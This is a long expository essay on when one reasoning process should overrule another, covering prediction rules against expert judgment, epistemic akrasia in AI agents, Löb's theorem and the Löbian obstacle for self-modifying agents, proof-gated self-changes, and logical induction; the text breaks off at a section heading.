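Suppose the transport program runs P and Q on 1,000 questions about whether a road will be slow or clear. P is right on 840 and Q on 880. When they disagree, exactly one is right, so Q must be right in more of the disagreements than P. But Q's lead can come entirely from one kind of disagreement.

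| Answers | Questions | P right | Q right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 840 | 780 | 780 |
| P "slow", Q "clear" | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| P "clear", Q "slow" | 100 | 20 | 80 |

If the agent lets Q overrule P only when P predicts slow traffic, the number of right answers falls from 840 to 820, even though Q is more reliable. If it lets Q overrule P only when Q predicts slow traffic, the number rises to 900, more than either procedure gets right alone. The agent therefore needs to know how often Q is right in the cases where Q would overrule P.

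### Statistical rules and expert judgment

People face the same choice when a formula and an expert disagree. A statistical prediction rule calculates a prediction from a few measured cues using a fixed formula. For example, researchers can use past medical records to find which symptoms and test results predict a disease, and a doctor can then enter a patient's values to get a diagnosis. The psychologist Paul Meehl compared such rules with clinicians' judgment in a 1954 book, and many researchers have repeated the comparison since.

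*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl) reviewed 136 studies and found that the formal method was almost always at least as accurate as informal judgment. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues), a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, found that formal methods were about 10% more accurate on average in predicting human health and behaviour. They were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. So in at least half of the studies the formal method had no substantial advantage in accuracy, though it may still have been cheaper than an expert.

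These comparisons mainly concern replacing the expert with the formula. An expert who is less accurate overall can still know something that the formula leaves out. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) describes an expert who sees two kinds of information, only one of which is available to an algorithm. Suppose a bus depot's formula predicts delays from the weather alone. The manager also knows which drivers are ill, but she badly misjudges the effect of snow. Even if her forecasts were worse than the formula's on most days, her knowledge of the drivers could still improve the formula's forecasts.

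### The broken-leg exception

Meehl illustrated this possibility with an imaginary rule that is very good at predicting whether a person will go to the cinema in a given week. Anyone who learns that the person has just broken a leg should ignore the rule, because the fracture isn't one of its inputs and is almost enough on its own to show that the person won't go.

Ahlstrom-Vij reports from the research on prediction rules that people see far more exceptions like the broken leg than there are. Suppose a rule is right on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no forecasts, and ten of its 100 errors concern people with broken legs. Someone who overrules it in only those ten cases gets 910 right. If she also overrules it in another 100 cases that seem special to her, but in which the rule is as accurate as usual, she corrects about nine errors and introduces about 91, which leaves her with 828. About 12 mistaken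 exceptions would cancel the benefit of the ten real ones.

In general, overruling a yes-or-no rule improves accuracy only if the rule is wrong in more than half of the cases where someone overrules it. That condition is hard to meet when the rule is right 90% of the time.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studied judges who made bail decisions with an algorithm's recommendations in front of them. When they overruled the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have done, and most did no better than if they had overruled it at random. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm when they overruled it. A court that banned overruling would probably make better decisions on average, but it would lose the improvements those judges made.

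*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found a more encouraging pattern among staff who screened calls to a child maltreatment hotline using a risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score misestimated the risk, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They may have noticed things about the case that conflicted with the score.

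This pattern alone doesn't show that most of the staff's overrides were improvements. If 50 of 1,000 scores are wrong, and staff reject 30% of the wrong scores and 10% of the right ones, they reject 15 wrong scores and 95 right ones. Their decisions respond to the tool's errors, but most of the scores they reject are right.

### The defection argument

Ahlstrom-Vij argues that accepting reliabilism makes people more tempted to see exceptions to rules everywhere. A reliabilist who tries to live by her theory regards any practical rule, such as deferring to recognized experts, as a means to reliability, so she should drop the rule whenever she would be more reliable without it. But people tend to overrate their own judgment, so she will often drop a rule she should have kept. He calls this "the problem of defection". In trying to improve on the rule, she would end up less reliable than someone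 who followed it simply because it was the thing to do.

He illustrates the loss of accuracy with an experiment described by the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. If a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest of the time, people typically predict green 75% of the time. If their guesses are unrelated to the order of the flashes, they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Rats in similar experiments always choose the more common option and are right 75% of the time.

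A reliabilist could reply that people should learn about this evidence and stop defecting. Ahlstrom-Vij agrees that reliabilism would recommend this, but he doubts that people can do it. Overconfidence usually persists even when people are rewarded for accuracy or warned to be careful. Winston Sieck and Hal Arkes reduced it in 2005 with intensive feedback of a kind people rarely get in ordinary life. Participants made a set of judgments, estimated how well their confidence matched their accuracy, studied graphs of the actual match, and then answered questions about what the graphs showed.

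His own remedy is for most people to treat reliable rules as fundamental norms that need no further justification, which leaves them no reason to make exceptions. For example, a science teacher could teach that responsible inquiry consists of following good methods, without mentioning that these methods are valuable because they are reliable. He calls this attitude "epistemic fetishism" and recommends it here, although he and Dunn later brought a similar charge against reliabilism.

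A few people would still have to think as reliabilists, because otherwise nobody would check whether the rules work or decide what to do when they conflict. He thinks these people could resist the temptation to defect if they were competent enough to know their own limits. They would also have to keep the theory fairly quiet, and he suggests discussing it only in academic journals that few people read.

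The evidence for this argument is incomplete. The studies he cites show that people in general abandon good rules and overrate themselves. None of them compares reliabilists with people who hold other theories, so they don't show that believing in reliabilism makes the problem worse. A doctor who only wants to cure her patients has just as much reason to look for exceptions to a diagnostic rule.

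A self-modifying agent could also get most of the benefit without the secrecy. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks most people can't hold reliability as their ultimate standard without letting it into their everyday decisions. A program could separate the two by having one component apply P without exceptions while another compares P with Q at fixed intervals. It could also log each exception it considered but didn't make, and whether that exception would have been right, which would give it the detailed feedback that people lack. Until it had such a log, however, it would make the wrong prediction in cases that did warrant an exception, such as a broken leg.

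### A warning about one's own reasoning

Overruling can do harm even when the procedure that does it has a much better record than a clinician tempted to overrule. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli 2026) describes an AI agent that examines a software library and correctly infers that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, although it hasn't found a specific mistake in this one. The warning is misleading here, but the agent can't know that.

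The warning is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about whether one's reasoning was sound. The altimeter reading that gave Christensen's pilot reason to doubt her fuel calculation was also higher-order evidence. The source code, by contrast, is direct evidence about whether the function is safe.

Suppose the agent has a component that judges whether its conclusions are justified, which Agolli calls its self-assessment. This component accepts the warning, but the agent still believes that the function is unsafe. This is epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while also believing that one's evidence doesn't justify it.

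A designer could rule out this state by making the agent give up every conclusion that its self-assessment rejects. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires this. Some hold that the warning removes the justification the source code provided. Michael Titelbaum thinks that the agent should instead give up its mistaken judgment about what is justified. Others hold that the source code can justify the belief while the warning justifies the doubt, so the agent may rationally keep both.

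One argument for the veto doesn't depend on who is right about rationality. If warnings are usually accurate, and the agent can't tell which ones are misleading, heeding all of them works better than ignoring all of them. Agolli finds this argument in the work of the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, who thinks that people can't normally do better by heeding only the accurate warnings, because they would need to be sensitive to mistakes they had failed to detect.

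An artificial agent might have that sensitivity in one part of its program but not in another. The process that decides which conclusions to keep could respond to an internal signal of sound reasoning that the agent's self-assessment can't access. Agolli calls such an agent "dissociated" if its self-assessment also has no record of how well that process works.

### The 1,000 warned conclusions

In Agolli's example, 1,000 of an agent's conclusions have each drawn a warning. The warning is correct for the 900 that came from unsound reasoning and wrong for the 100 that came from sound reasoning. The signal is present for 95 of the 100 sound conclusions, but for only 45 of the 900 unsound ones. The self-assessment has no access to the signal, but it does have the result of a fallible check of the reasoning. The process that keeps conclusions doesn't use that result.

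| Signal | Check | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Not favourable | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Not favourable | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment approves a conclusion if, given the result of the check, it is more likely than not to be sound. It therefore approves the 60 conclusions with a favourable check, of which 40 are sound, and rejects the other 940. Keeping a sound conclusion earns one point, keeping an unsound one loses one point, and giving up a conclusion earns nothing.

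| Policy | Sound kept | Unsound kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep everything | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep what the self-assessment approves | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Keep what has the signal | 95 | 45 | 50 |
| Keep what has the signal, with a veto | 38 | 1 | 37 |

The self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions, because it approves 40 sound ones and rejects 880 unsound ones. But the veto changes the outcome only when the self-assessment rejects a conclusion that the agent would otherwise keep. There are 101 such conclusions, 57 sound and 44 unsound, so vetoing them lowers the score by 13.

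Agolli explains this as a selection effect. Only about 6% of the conclusions that the self-assessment rejects are sound. But the agent keeps a rejected conclusion only when the signal is present, which mostly happens when the reasoning was sound, so 56% of the rejected conclusions it keeps are sound. The self-assessment's errors are therefore concentrated in the cases where the veto applies.

The self-assessment's 920 correct judgments are also only 20 more than the 900 it would get by rejecting every warned conclusion, and the signal alone classifies 950 correctly. The less reliable process therefore has the veto in this example. But the example about slow roads shows that a veto can also do harm when the more reliable process has it, because a veto acts on only one kind of disagreement.

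The result depends heavily on the numbers. If the agent loses two points instead of one for keeping an unsound conclusion, it scores 5 without the veto and 36 with it. The veto does better whenever that penalty is above about 1.3 points. The result also requires an extremely accurate signal. If the signal were present for 90% of sound conclusions and 10% of unsound ones, regardless of the check's result, the agent would keep 54 sound and 88 unsound conclusions that its self-assessment rejected, and the veto would be an improvement. Agolli states these assumptions explicitly and offers the example only to show that such an agent is possible.

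### When a veto is harmless

Agolli also states a general condition under which an agent can safely let its self-assessment decide whether to keep a conclusion. The condition is that the information used by the process that keeps conclusions adds no evidence about whether the reasoning was sound, once the self-assessment's information is taken into account. An agent that relies on its self-assessment then never gives up a conclusion it would keep if it used both sets of information, whatever the relative value of keeping sound conclusions and avoiding unsound ones. If the condition fails, then for some relative values an agent that relies on the self-assessment alone gives up a conclusion worth keeping. This result applies the value of information, the same principle behind an agent's preference for a successor with an extra sensor.

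The condition fails in the table. When the check is not favourable, a conclusion has a 56% chance of being sound if the signal is present, but less than a 0.4% chance if it is absent. For the condition to hold, both figures would have to be about 6%. The signal would then be redundant, and an agent would have no good reason to keep rejected conclusions because of it.

### Checking a conclusion instead of withdrawing it

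The self-assessment is informative in this example. Of the conclusions that the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 that the self-assessment rejects are unsound, compared with one of the 39 that it approves. Agolli therefore proposes that a negative assessment should trigger further scrutiny but not automatic withdrawal. It should force a withdrawal only if there is evidence that this would help the agent separate sound from unsound reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep.

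Suppose the agent reports its conclusions to other investigators. It gains one point for each sound report and loses one point for each unsound report. It can also give up 0.2 points to verify a conclusion before reporting it. Verification always reveals whether the reasoning was sound, so it prevents an unsound report. The agent has these options for the 140 conclusions with the signal.

| Policy for reports | Score |
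|---|---|
| Withhold whatever the self-assessment rejects | 37 |
| Report everything unchecked | 50 |
| Check everything | 67 |
| Check only what the self-assessment rejects | 73.8 |

Checking a conclusion is worthwhile when the chance that it is unsound exceeds the loss from checking it. That chance is about 44% for the disputed conclusions and 3% for the others. The agent does best to keep using a disputed conclusion in its own reasoning and to check it before telling anyone else. Agolli adds that the agent may have good reason to postpone any irreversible action until it finishes the check.

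This arrangement leaves the agent akratic, which may be a reason for designers to remove the conflict another way. They could give the self-assessment access to the signal. It would then approve all 140 conclusions, because each would be more likely sound than not. Agolli favours this as long as the self-assessment also keeps its independent checks.

He objects to training an agent only to make its conclusions and self-assessments agree, because the agent can do this by making either one worse. In his example, an auditing agent concludes that a company paid an invoice twice because two ledger entries share an identifier, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. The agent correctly rejects the conclusion in its self-assessment but keeps it anyway. Its conflict looks the same from the outside as that of the agent that found the security flaw, and it should give up its conclusion.

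He makes the point more precise with two groups of 1,000 warned conclusions. In each group, 100 conclusions are sound, the agent keeps 140, and the self-assessment rejects everything. In the first group, 95 of the 140 are sound, so a veto lowers the score from 50 to 0. In the second, only 45 are sound, so a veto raises the score from −50 to 0. The agent and its self-assessment disagree on 140 conclusions in both groups, so counting disagreements alone can't distinguish them.

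### What language models can detect about their own errors

Agolli bases the idea of a dissociated agent partly on studies of language models. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal states whether its answer is correct. Hadas Orgad and colleagues reported in 2025 that such probes detected errors better than the model did when asked whether its answer was true. For one model and one set of questions, the probe scored 0.85 and the model's self-report scored 0.74. This score is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

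Orgad's group found that a model may encode the right answer yet keep giving a wrong one. Other studies suggest that models do use some internal signs of confidence. Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues measured a model's confidence by the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer. The models they studied were very likely to change their answers in response to contrary advice when confidence was below a certain level, but abruptly became resistant above it. In 2026 Kumaran and another group of colleagues reported causal evidence that internal confidence also influences whether a model declines to answer.

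Models seem to have only limited access to such states when they report on themselves. In 2025 Jack Lindsey inserted representations of known concepts into models' internal states and asked the models about those states. Even under the best conditions, the most capable models he tested succeeded in only about 20% of trials. Felix Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same behaviour, but only on simple tasks. Jiawei Wang and colleagues found in 2026 that models' stated confidence did not guide their decisions about when to decline, even when penalties for errors made declining the best choice.

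These results make a dissociated agent plausible, but Agolli acknowledges that no study has found one. The studies measured whether answers were correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. No one has shown that a signal of sound reasoning determines which conclusions a model keeps after a credible warning without also showing up in the model's self-assessment. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The signal in his example would score 0.95 on the measure that gave Orgad's probe 0.85, and her group's probes worked poorly when moved from one set of questions to another. A weaker signal might still justify keeping a few conclusions where it was especially strong.

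He suggests testing for dissociation by changing one thing at a time. Researchers could strengthen or weaken the internal signal while keeping the warning the same, and see whether the agent kept different conclusions without changing its self-assessment. They could then leave the signal alone and vary the evaluator's record. A dissociated agent should change its self-assessment in response but still keep the conclusions for which the signal is strong.

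### What the overruling process needs to know

A clinician who overrules a good formula because she feels sure resembles an agent that keeps a conclusion against a reliable evaluator because of an internal signal. Studies of experts suggest that the clinician will usually do worse, while in Agolli's example the agent does better because its signal carries information that the evaluator and the self-assessment lack. The clinician's feeling often gives her no information about where the formula goes wrong. She should overrule the formula when she knows something it leaves out, such as a broken leg.

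But extra information justifies overruling a process only if it is strong enough to reverse the decision after taking account of what that process already knows. The self-assessment has the result of the check, which the process that keeps conclusions lacks. An unfavourable check reduces the chance that a conclusion with the signal is sound from 68% to 56%. That is a good reason to look again, but if wrongly keeping the conclusion would be as bad as wrongly giving it up, it isn't a good enough reason to give it up. A broken leg, by contrast, reduces the chance of a trip to the cinema to almost nothing, which is enough to reverse a prediction that the person will go.

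An agent can find out whether one process is reliable enough to overrule another by recording which one was right in the cases where it would do so. Such cases can be scarce. The agent in the example gets only 101 from 1,000 conclusions that drew a warning, and the split of 57 to 44 is weak evidence, since a fair coin would produce at least 57 heads in 101 tosses about 12% of the time. The agent would need roughly 370 disputed conclusions, or about 3,700 warnings, to have an 80% chance of confirming an advantage of this size at the usual 5% significance level. It collects this evidence if it checks disputed conclusions, but if it simply withdraws them, it may never learn how many were sound.

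## What an agent can prove about the reasoning it adopts

A record of past answers always leaves some chance that Q is worse than P. An agent that can't accept that chance could refuse to change until it has a mathematical proof that the change is an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that works this way. But a good successor will also act on proofs, so the agent has to prove that acting on such proofs leads to good results. Theorems by Gödel (1931) and Löb (1955) imply that a consistent agent can't prove this in general about its own proof system.

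### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs, and it can rewrite both. Its memory also holds axioms. They describe how each instruction changes the memory, what code the machine started with, what its designers know about the environment, and how to score its performance over the rest of its life, including the cost of computing. The machine then repeats these steps:

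1. The searcher runs a short program that writes a candidate rewrite and builds a proof line by line. Each line must be an axiom, a consequence of earlier lines by a fixed rule, or a record of what the machine's memory currently contains, so an invalid step can't get in.
2. The machine checks whether the last line is a "target theorem". This states that running the rewrite at a given moment has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone.
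3. If it is, and that moment hasn't passed, the machine waits for it and runs the rewrite, which may replace all the software, including the searcher. Otherwise the search continues.

Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal, meaning that running it has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. This follows almost directly from the target theorem, because leaving the code alone includes the option of finding a better rewrite later. Suppose a rewrite would raise the transport program's reliability from 80% to 85% but use up the memory the searcher needs. If the searcher would otherwise find a rewrite that reaches 95% within an hour, the target theorem is false for the 85% rewrite, even though that rewrite improves on the current program.

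The theorem assumes that designers can express the utility function formally and that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never prove both a statement and its negation. Consistency doesn't seem to be enough, because consistent axioms can still be false. Suppose an axiom states that the two sensors on each bridge always agree. It may be consistent with all the other axioms, and the machine could then prove that it should save time by ignoring one sensor on every bridge, but this rewrite is optimal only if the axiom is true.

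The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will find any rewrite. The initial searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs and gives less to longer ones. If there are ten possible instructions, a particular 20-instruction program gets about 1/10^20 of the time, so the search could take around 10^20 times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber hopes the machine will prove early on that it should replace the searcher with a faster one.

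Even with unlimited time, a Gödel machine must ignore every improvement whose usefulness its axioms are too weak to prove. Schmidhuber thinks this shouldn't worry us, because humans can't do much either when no proof exists. That seems too pessimistic about other methods, since the Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score on software repairs without proving that its changes would help.

Rewriting the searcher raises a further problem, because the machine seems to need to assume that whatever it proves is true in order to prove that a faster search is worthwhile. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worth the short time needed to install the change. But finding rewrites sooner is useful only if those rewrites are good, and the machine would install them because it had proved that they were.

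### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

Let T be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference that a computer can check, with enough arithmetic to describe computer programs. Statements and proofs can be encoded as numbers, so "T proves A" can be expressed as the arithmetic statement that some number encodes a proof of A in T. Logicians write this statement as □A. T is sound if everything it proves is true. In that case, □A → A ("if T proves A, then A") holds for every statement A.

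Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, states that if T is consistent, it can't prove that it is consistent. Martin Löb's theorem, from 1955, is more general:

If T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

T can therefore prove that its proofs of A are trustworthy only when it can prove A anyway. The proof relies on three facts about T:

- If T proves A, then T proves □A, because T can check the proof by calculation.
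- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- T proves □A → □□A.

It also uses Gödel's method of constructing statements that refer to themselves. For any A, there is a statement L that T proves equivalent to □L → A. Now suppose T proves □A → A.

1. By the choice of L, T proves L → (□L → A).
2. By the first two facts, T proves □L → (□□L → □A).
3. By the third fact, T proves □L → □□L, and so □L → □A.
4. Since T proves □A → A, it also proves □L → A.
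5. But □L → A is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. By the first fact, T then proves □L, and step 4 gives A.

Gödel's theorem is the case where A is "0 = 1". T is consistent if it doesn't prove 0 = 1, and since 0 = 1 is false, T's consistency is equivalent to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If T proved this formula, by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that the same argument affects standard theories of rational agents. If □A means "the agent knows A", the usual logics of knowledge include counterparts of the three facts and also assume that whatever the agent knows is true. Once such a logic can express self-referring statements, Löb's argument proves every statement in it. The usual logics of belief have the same problem, because they assume that the agent never believes a contradiction, which is enough to derive a contradiction in the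 logic itself. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid this.

### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for self-modifying agents. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in T that the action will achieve its goal, and it considers building a successor with the same goal, system and rule. The agent would hardly need a successor if it could check each of the successor's actions in advance, so it has to reason about them in general. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares later called this kind of reasoning about a more capable successor "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who held that nobody can predict in detail what a much more intelligent mind will do.

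The agent would like to argue that because the successor will do b only if T proves that b achieves the goal, whatever the successor does will achieve the goal. This inference requires □A → A (if T proves A, then A is true) for statements whose proofs the agent has never seen. By Löb's theorem, T proves □A → A only for statements A that it already proves. If T is consistent, the agent therefore can't make the inference in general, and this argument doesn't let it approve the successor.

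The agent could try a stronger system. Let T1 be T together with every statement of the form □A → A, where □ still means "T proves". If T is sound, so is T1, and an agent that reasons in T1 can approve a successor that reasons in T. But T1 can't prove its own soundness, so the agent can't approve a successor that reasons in T1. Adding the soundness of T1 gives T2, and an agent that reasons in T2 can approve a successor that reasons in T1 but not one that reasons in T2, and so on. An agent that starts with T5 is therefore back to T after five rewrites and can approve no more. One that starts with T1000 reaches the same point after a thousand. The agent can also prove less after each rewrite. For example, T5 proves that T4 is consistent, and T4 does not.

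*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a simpler case, in which a machine builds an assistant to prove theorems. Suppose the machine may open a bridge once it has verified A, the statement that the bridge will hold. Its own proof checker handles 100 lines per second. The assistant's checker accepts exactly the same proofs but handles 10,000 lines per second. Given a million-line proof of A, the assistant reports after 100 seconds that it is valid. The machine has now established that T proves A, but it may act only on A itself, and T gives it no general way to infer A from the fact that T proves A. It therefore has to spend nearly three hours checking every line itself, even though the result is already known.

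If the machine had to prove that acting on a checker's verdicts would always be safe, it couldn't approve even an exact copy of the checker it already uses, so the assistant's speed doesn't cause the problem.

The obvious repair is to let the machine act on "T proves A" as well as on A. Weaver agrees that this solves the assistant problem, but describes two cases where it fails. In one, the machine needs "A(n) for every number n" but has proved only "for every number n, T proves A(n)". No consistent T can always derive the first claim from the second. To see why, let A(n) be "n doesn't encode a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T can show that each A(n) is provable, because either A(n) is true and a calculation verifies it, or T is inconsistent and proves everything. If T could then conclude A(n) for every n, it would have proved its own consistency.

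In the other case, the machine proves "either A, or T proves A" without finding out which. A proof of either one would permit the action, but the machine has neither. It can't solve this by deleting every "T proves" from its theorems, because that can turn a true theorem into a false statement. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, proves that if it proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1. With the references to proof deleted, this becomes "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

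### Checkers that accept nothing new

An agent can often replace its checker without proving that either checker is sound. It can try to prove a more modest claim:

if the new checker accepts A, then the old checker would accept some proof of A.

This claim concerns only what two programs accept. It doesn't go from provability to truth, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it.

The web page *Milawa* describes how Jared Davis's theorem prover of the same name replaces its proof checker with more powerful ones. The first checker, A, is short enough for mathematicians to verify by reading it. A more powerful checker, B, takes over only after A has checked a proof that B accepts only formulas A would accept. B then checks the same kind of proof about C, and so on. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes ten such extensions. The later checkers can accept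 a large step, such as simplifying a formula with known rules, that would otherwise take many small steps.

The finished prover found the proofs about B, C and the rest, and it wrote them in a form that A could check. Using the finished prover this way might look rule-circular, but it isn't, because even an unreliable source can supply the proofs if a trusted checker goes through every line.

Milawa avoids the problem Weaver's machine faces because its designers let it use any checker that passes this test. It never has to derive a statement from the fact that the statement is provable. Under this rule, later checkers can work faster than A but can't prove anything that A couldn't. An agent limited to such changes could never adopt a useful new axiom or drop a false one.

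Milawa lets users define new functions, but a bad definition can make its logic inconsistent. For example, Milawa can prove that no number a equals a + 1. If a user could define a function by f(x) = 1 + f(x), then f(0) would equal 1 + f(0), which contradicts that theorem. Milawa therefore accepts a recursive definition only with a proof that the function always finishes.

All of this depends on the first checker. Davis and Myreen used another theorem prover, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that the 1,700 lines of code in its core follow that logic, and that the software running this code executes it correctly. Together, these results mean that Milawa will never accept a false statement as a theorem, however it extends itself. Gödel's theorem allows this because the proof is in HOL4, whose logic can prove things that Milawa's can't, including Milawa's consistency. The guarantee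 still depends on an unverified 200-line program that allocates memory at the start, and on the processor behaving as specified.

### Changes that come with their own proofs

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes similar discipline for self-modifying programs in general. Researchers have built programming languages in which a program can inspect and change the rules that run it, but they found such programs very hard to reason about. Mitchell Wand gave one reason in 1998. In the setting he studied, where programs can examine code in full, two pieces of code are always interchangeable only if they are identical apart from the names of their variables. An engineer then can't justify replacing a slow routine with a fast one just by showing that both give the same results, because another part of the program might respond to the difference in the code.

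Amin's design separates the system that changes from a proposer and a gate. The proposer can be a person, a search program or a language model. It submits a change with evidence that it meets a stated policy, and a small, trusted gate checks the evidence. In the strictest version, the evidence is a formal proof. A careless proposer wastes time but can't get a bad change past a correct gate. Amin thinks this is now practical because proof checkers work at a large scale and language models can write both the changes and the proofs.

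In a demonstration, the system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The gate's policy requires each change to be a conservative extension, meaning that it preserves what the interpreter already did. One proposed change made applying a number to other numbers multiply them, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate accepted this change after the proof checker Lean verified its proof. It rejected a change that doubled every numerical result, because no proof could show that this preserved the old behaviour. A program can also change the gate's policy, but only through another gate one level up.

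Amin's gate avoids the Löbian obstacle because the proposer has to prove something about the interpreter's results, not that everything the gate's logic proves is true. Whether this helps an agent depends on the policy. If the transport program wrongly concludes that rain normally brings slow traffic and crowded trains together, a policy of conservative extension would require the gate to reject a reasoner that corrects this answer. A policy that every answer must meet some specification would allow corrections, but someone would have to specify what good reasoning is. Amin leaves open what logicians can prove about systems that go through many such changes.

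### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver's own solution lets the machine act on proofs it hasn't seen. It adds a new notion to T, that a statement is assertible, meaning that it has a perfect rational justification. The rules for it include these:

- If A, then A is assertible.
- If A → B and A are both assertible, then B is assertible.
- "A(n) for every n" is assertible exactly when each A(n) is.
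- "A or B" is assertible exactly when A is assertible or B is.

Weaver deliberately omits the rule that would let us infer A from "A is assertible". Adopting it would mean assuming that all justifications are sound, including those that use the rule itself. Weaver shows the danger with a statement L that is equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L holds, then L is not assertible, but by the first rule it is assertible, so L must be false. With the omitted rule, we could add that if L were assertible, L would be true. Since L is false, it would follow that L is not assertible. But that is equivalent to L, so we would have a contradiction. Without the omitted rule, the argument stops at the conclusion that L is false. Weaver also gives up the assumption that every statement about assertibility is either true or false, since this too would cause problems.

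The extended system can prove that everything it proves is assertible. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out because assertible doesn't mean true. Weaver then changes the machine's permissions so that whenever it may act on A, it may also act on "A is assertible". The machine may now open the bridge as soon as it has the assistant's report. If it knows that each A(n) is provable, then each is assertible, so "A(n) for every n" is assertible too. "Either A, or A is provable" also implies that A is assertible, because this follows in both cases.

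The new permission takes the place of the missing rule. The machine never concludes that the bridge will hold, but its designers let it act on the weaker conclusion that this statement is assertible. This is reasonable if T is sound, because Weaver shows that the extended system then never proves a false statement of arithmetic to be assertible.

### Successors that act for themselves

Weaver's assistant only reports proofs, and the machine decides what to do. Approving a successor that will act by itself is harder, because the agent has to vouch for all the successor's decisions in advance. Weaver suggests that one could avoid this by limiting which parts of its code an agent may rewrite.

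Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered a way to approve independent successors, which they called parametric polymorphism. In one version, T gains a symbol κ for a whole number that nobody specifies, and an axiom of the following form for every statement A(κ):

if κ > 0 and the extended system proves A(κ), then A(κ − 1).

This is almost a claim that the system is sound, but replacing κ with κ − 1 weakens it enough to avoid Löb's theorem. If T is sound, the new axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. They are trivially true when κ is 0. If they are true when κ is 5, then everything the extended system proves is true when κ is 5, and that is enough to make the axioms true when κ is 6. The same reasoning extends to 7 and every larger number.

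Suppose the transport program must never recommend a closed bridge. Each day it acts only if it can prove that its action keeps the recommendations safe that day and for the next κ days. It has checked today's recommendations and wants to hand over tomorrow to a successor with the same rule. The successor will act only if it can prove that the recommendations will be safe tomorrow and for κ days after that. From the existence of such a proof, the new axiom lets the program conclude that they will be safe until κ − 1 days after tomorrow, which is κ days after today, so it can approve the successor. If κ is 0, the program only has to show that today's recommendations are safe. The successor can approve another in the same way, and none of them needs a weaker system than the one before.

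This works for goals of avoiding something, but less well for goals of eventually achieving something. If the program's goal is for a successor to eventually find a faulty sensor, it has to consider the case where κ is 0, in which the axioms give it no reason to trust the successor's proofs.

Weaver constructs a related series of agents. The first may act if it can prove that its action makes a statement true, where the statement is "the goal is met" preceded by κ1 repetitions of "it is assertible that". Each later agent needs one fewer repetition than the one before, so κ1 = κ2 + 1, κ2 = κ3 + 1, and so on without end. Any finite number of these equations can hold together, so the system is consistent. But no ordinary whole numbers satisfy all of them, because repeatedly subtracting 1 eventually gives a number below zero. Weaver accepts that this is nonstandard and doubts that the problem,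 in its present form, has a standard solution.

### Trusting one's later beliefs

Another option is to give up certainty. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Their algorithm revises these probabilities each day as it finds more proofs. Each probability acts as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. The algorithm sets prices so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

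This condition leads to a form of self-trust. If the algorithm kept charging 60 cents for tickets that it could predict it would later price at 90 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy early and sell late. So in the long run, the algorithm's present probability for A, conditional on its later probability for A being above 0.9, is about 0.9 or higher. It doesn't need to see the proofs that will change its estimate. This resembles deferring to a guru, except that here the agent is uncertain about the results of its own future calculations.

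Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this because the trust is only approximate. Self-referring statements are also less of a problem. For example, the price of "the algorithm's probability for this statement today is below 0.5" settles near 50 cents.

Logical induction's guarantees hold in the limit, so an agent that wants to install Q has no date by which it can rely on them. A logical inductor's self-trust covers later beliefs of the same algorithm, and Q may work quite differently. The known algorithm is also far too slow to run on real problems. Still, other researchers have adopted the idea of settling for less than proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, avoids exact self-verification and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

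### Objections to asking for a proof

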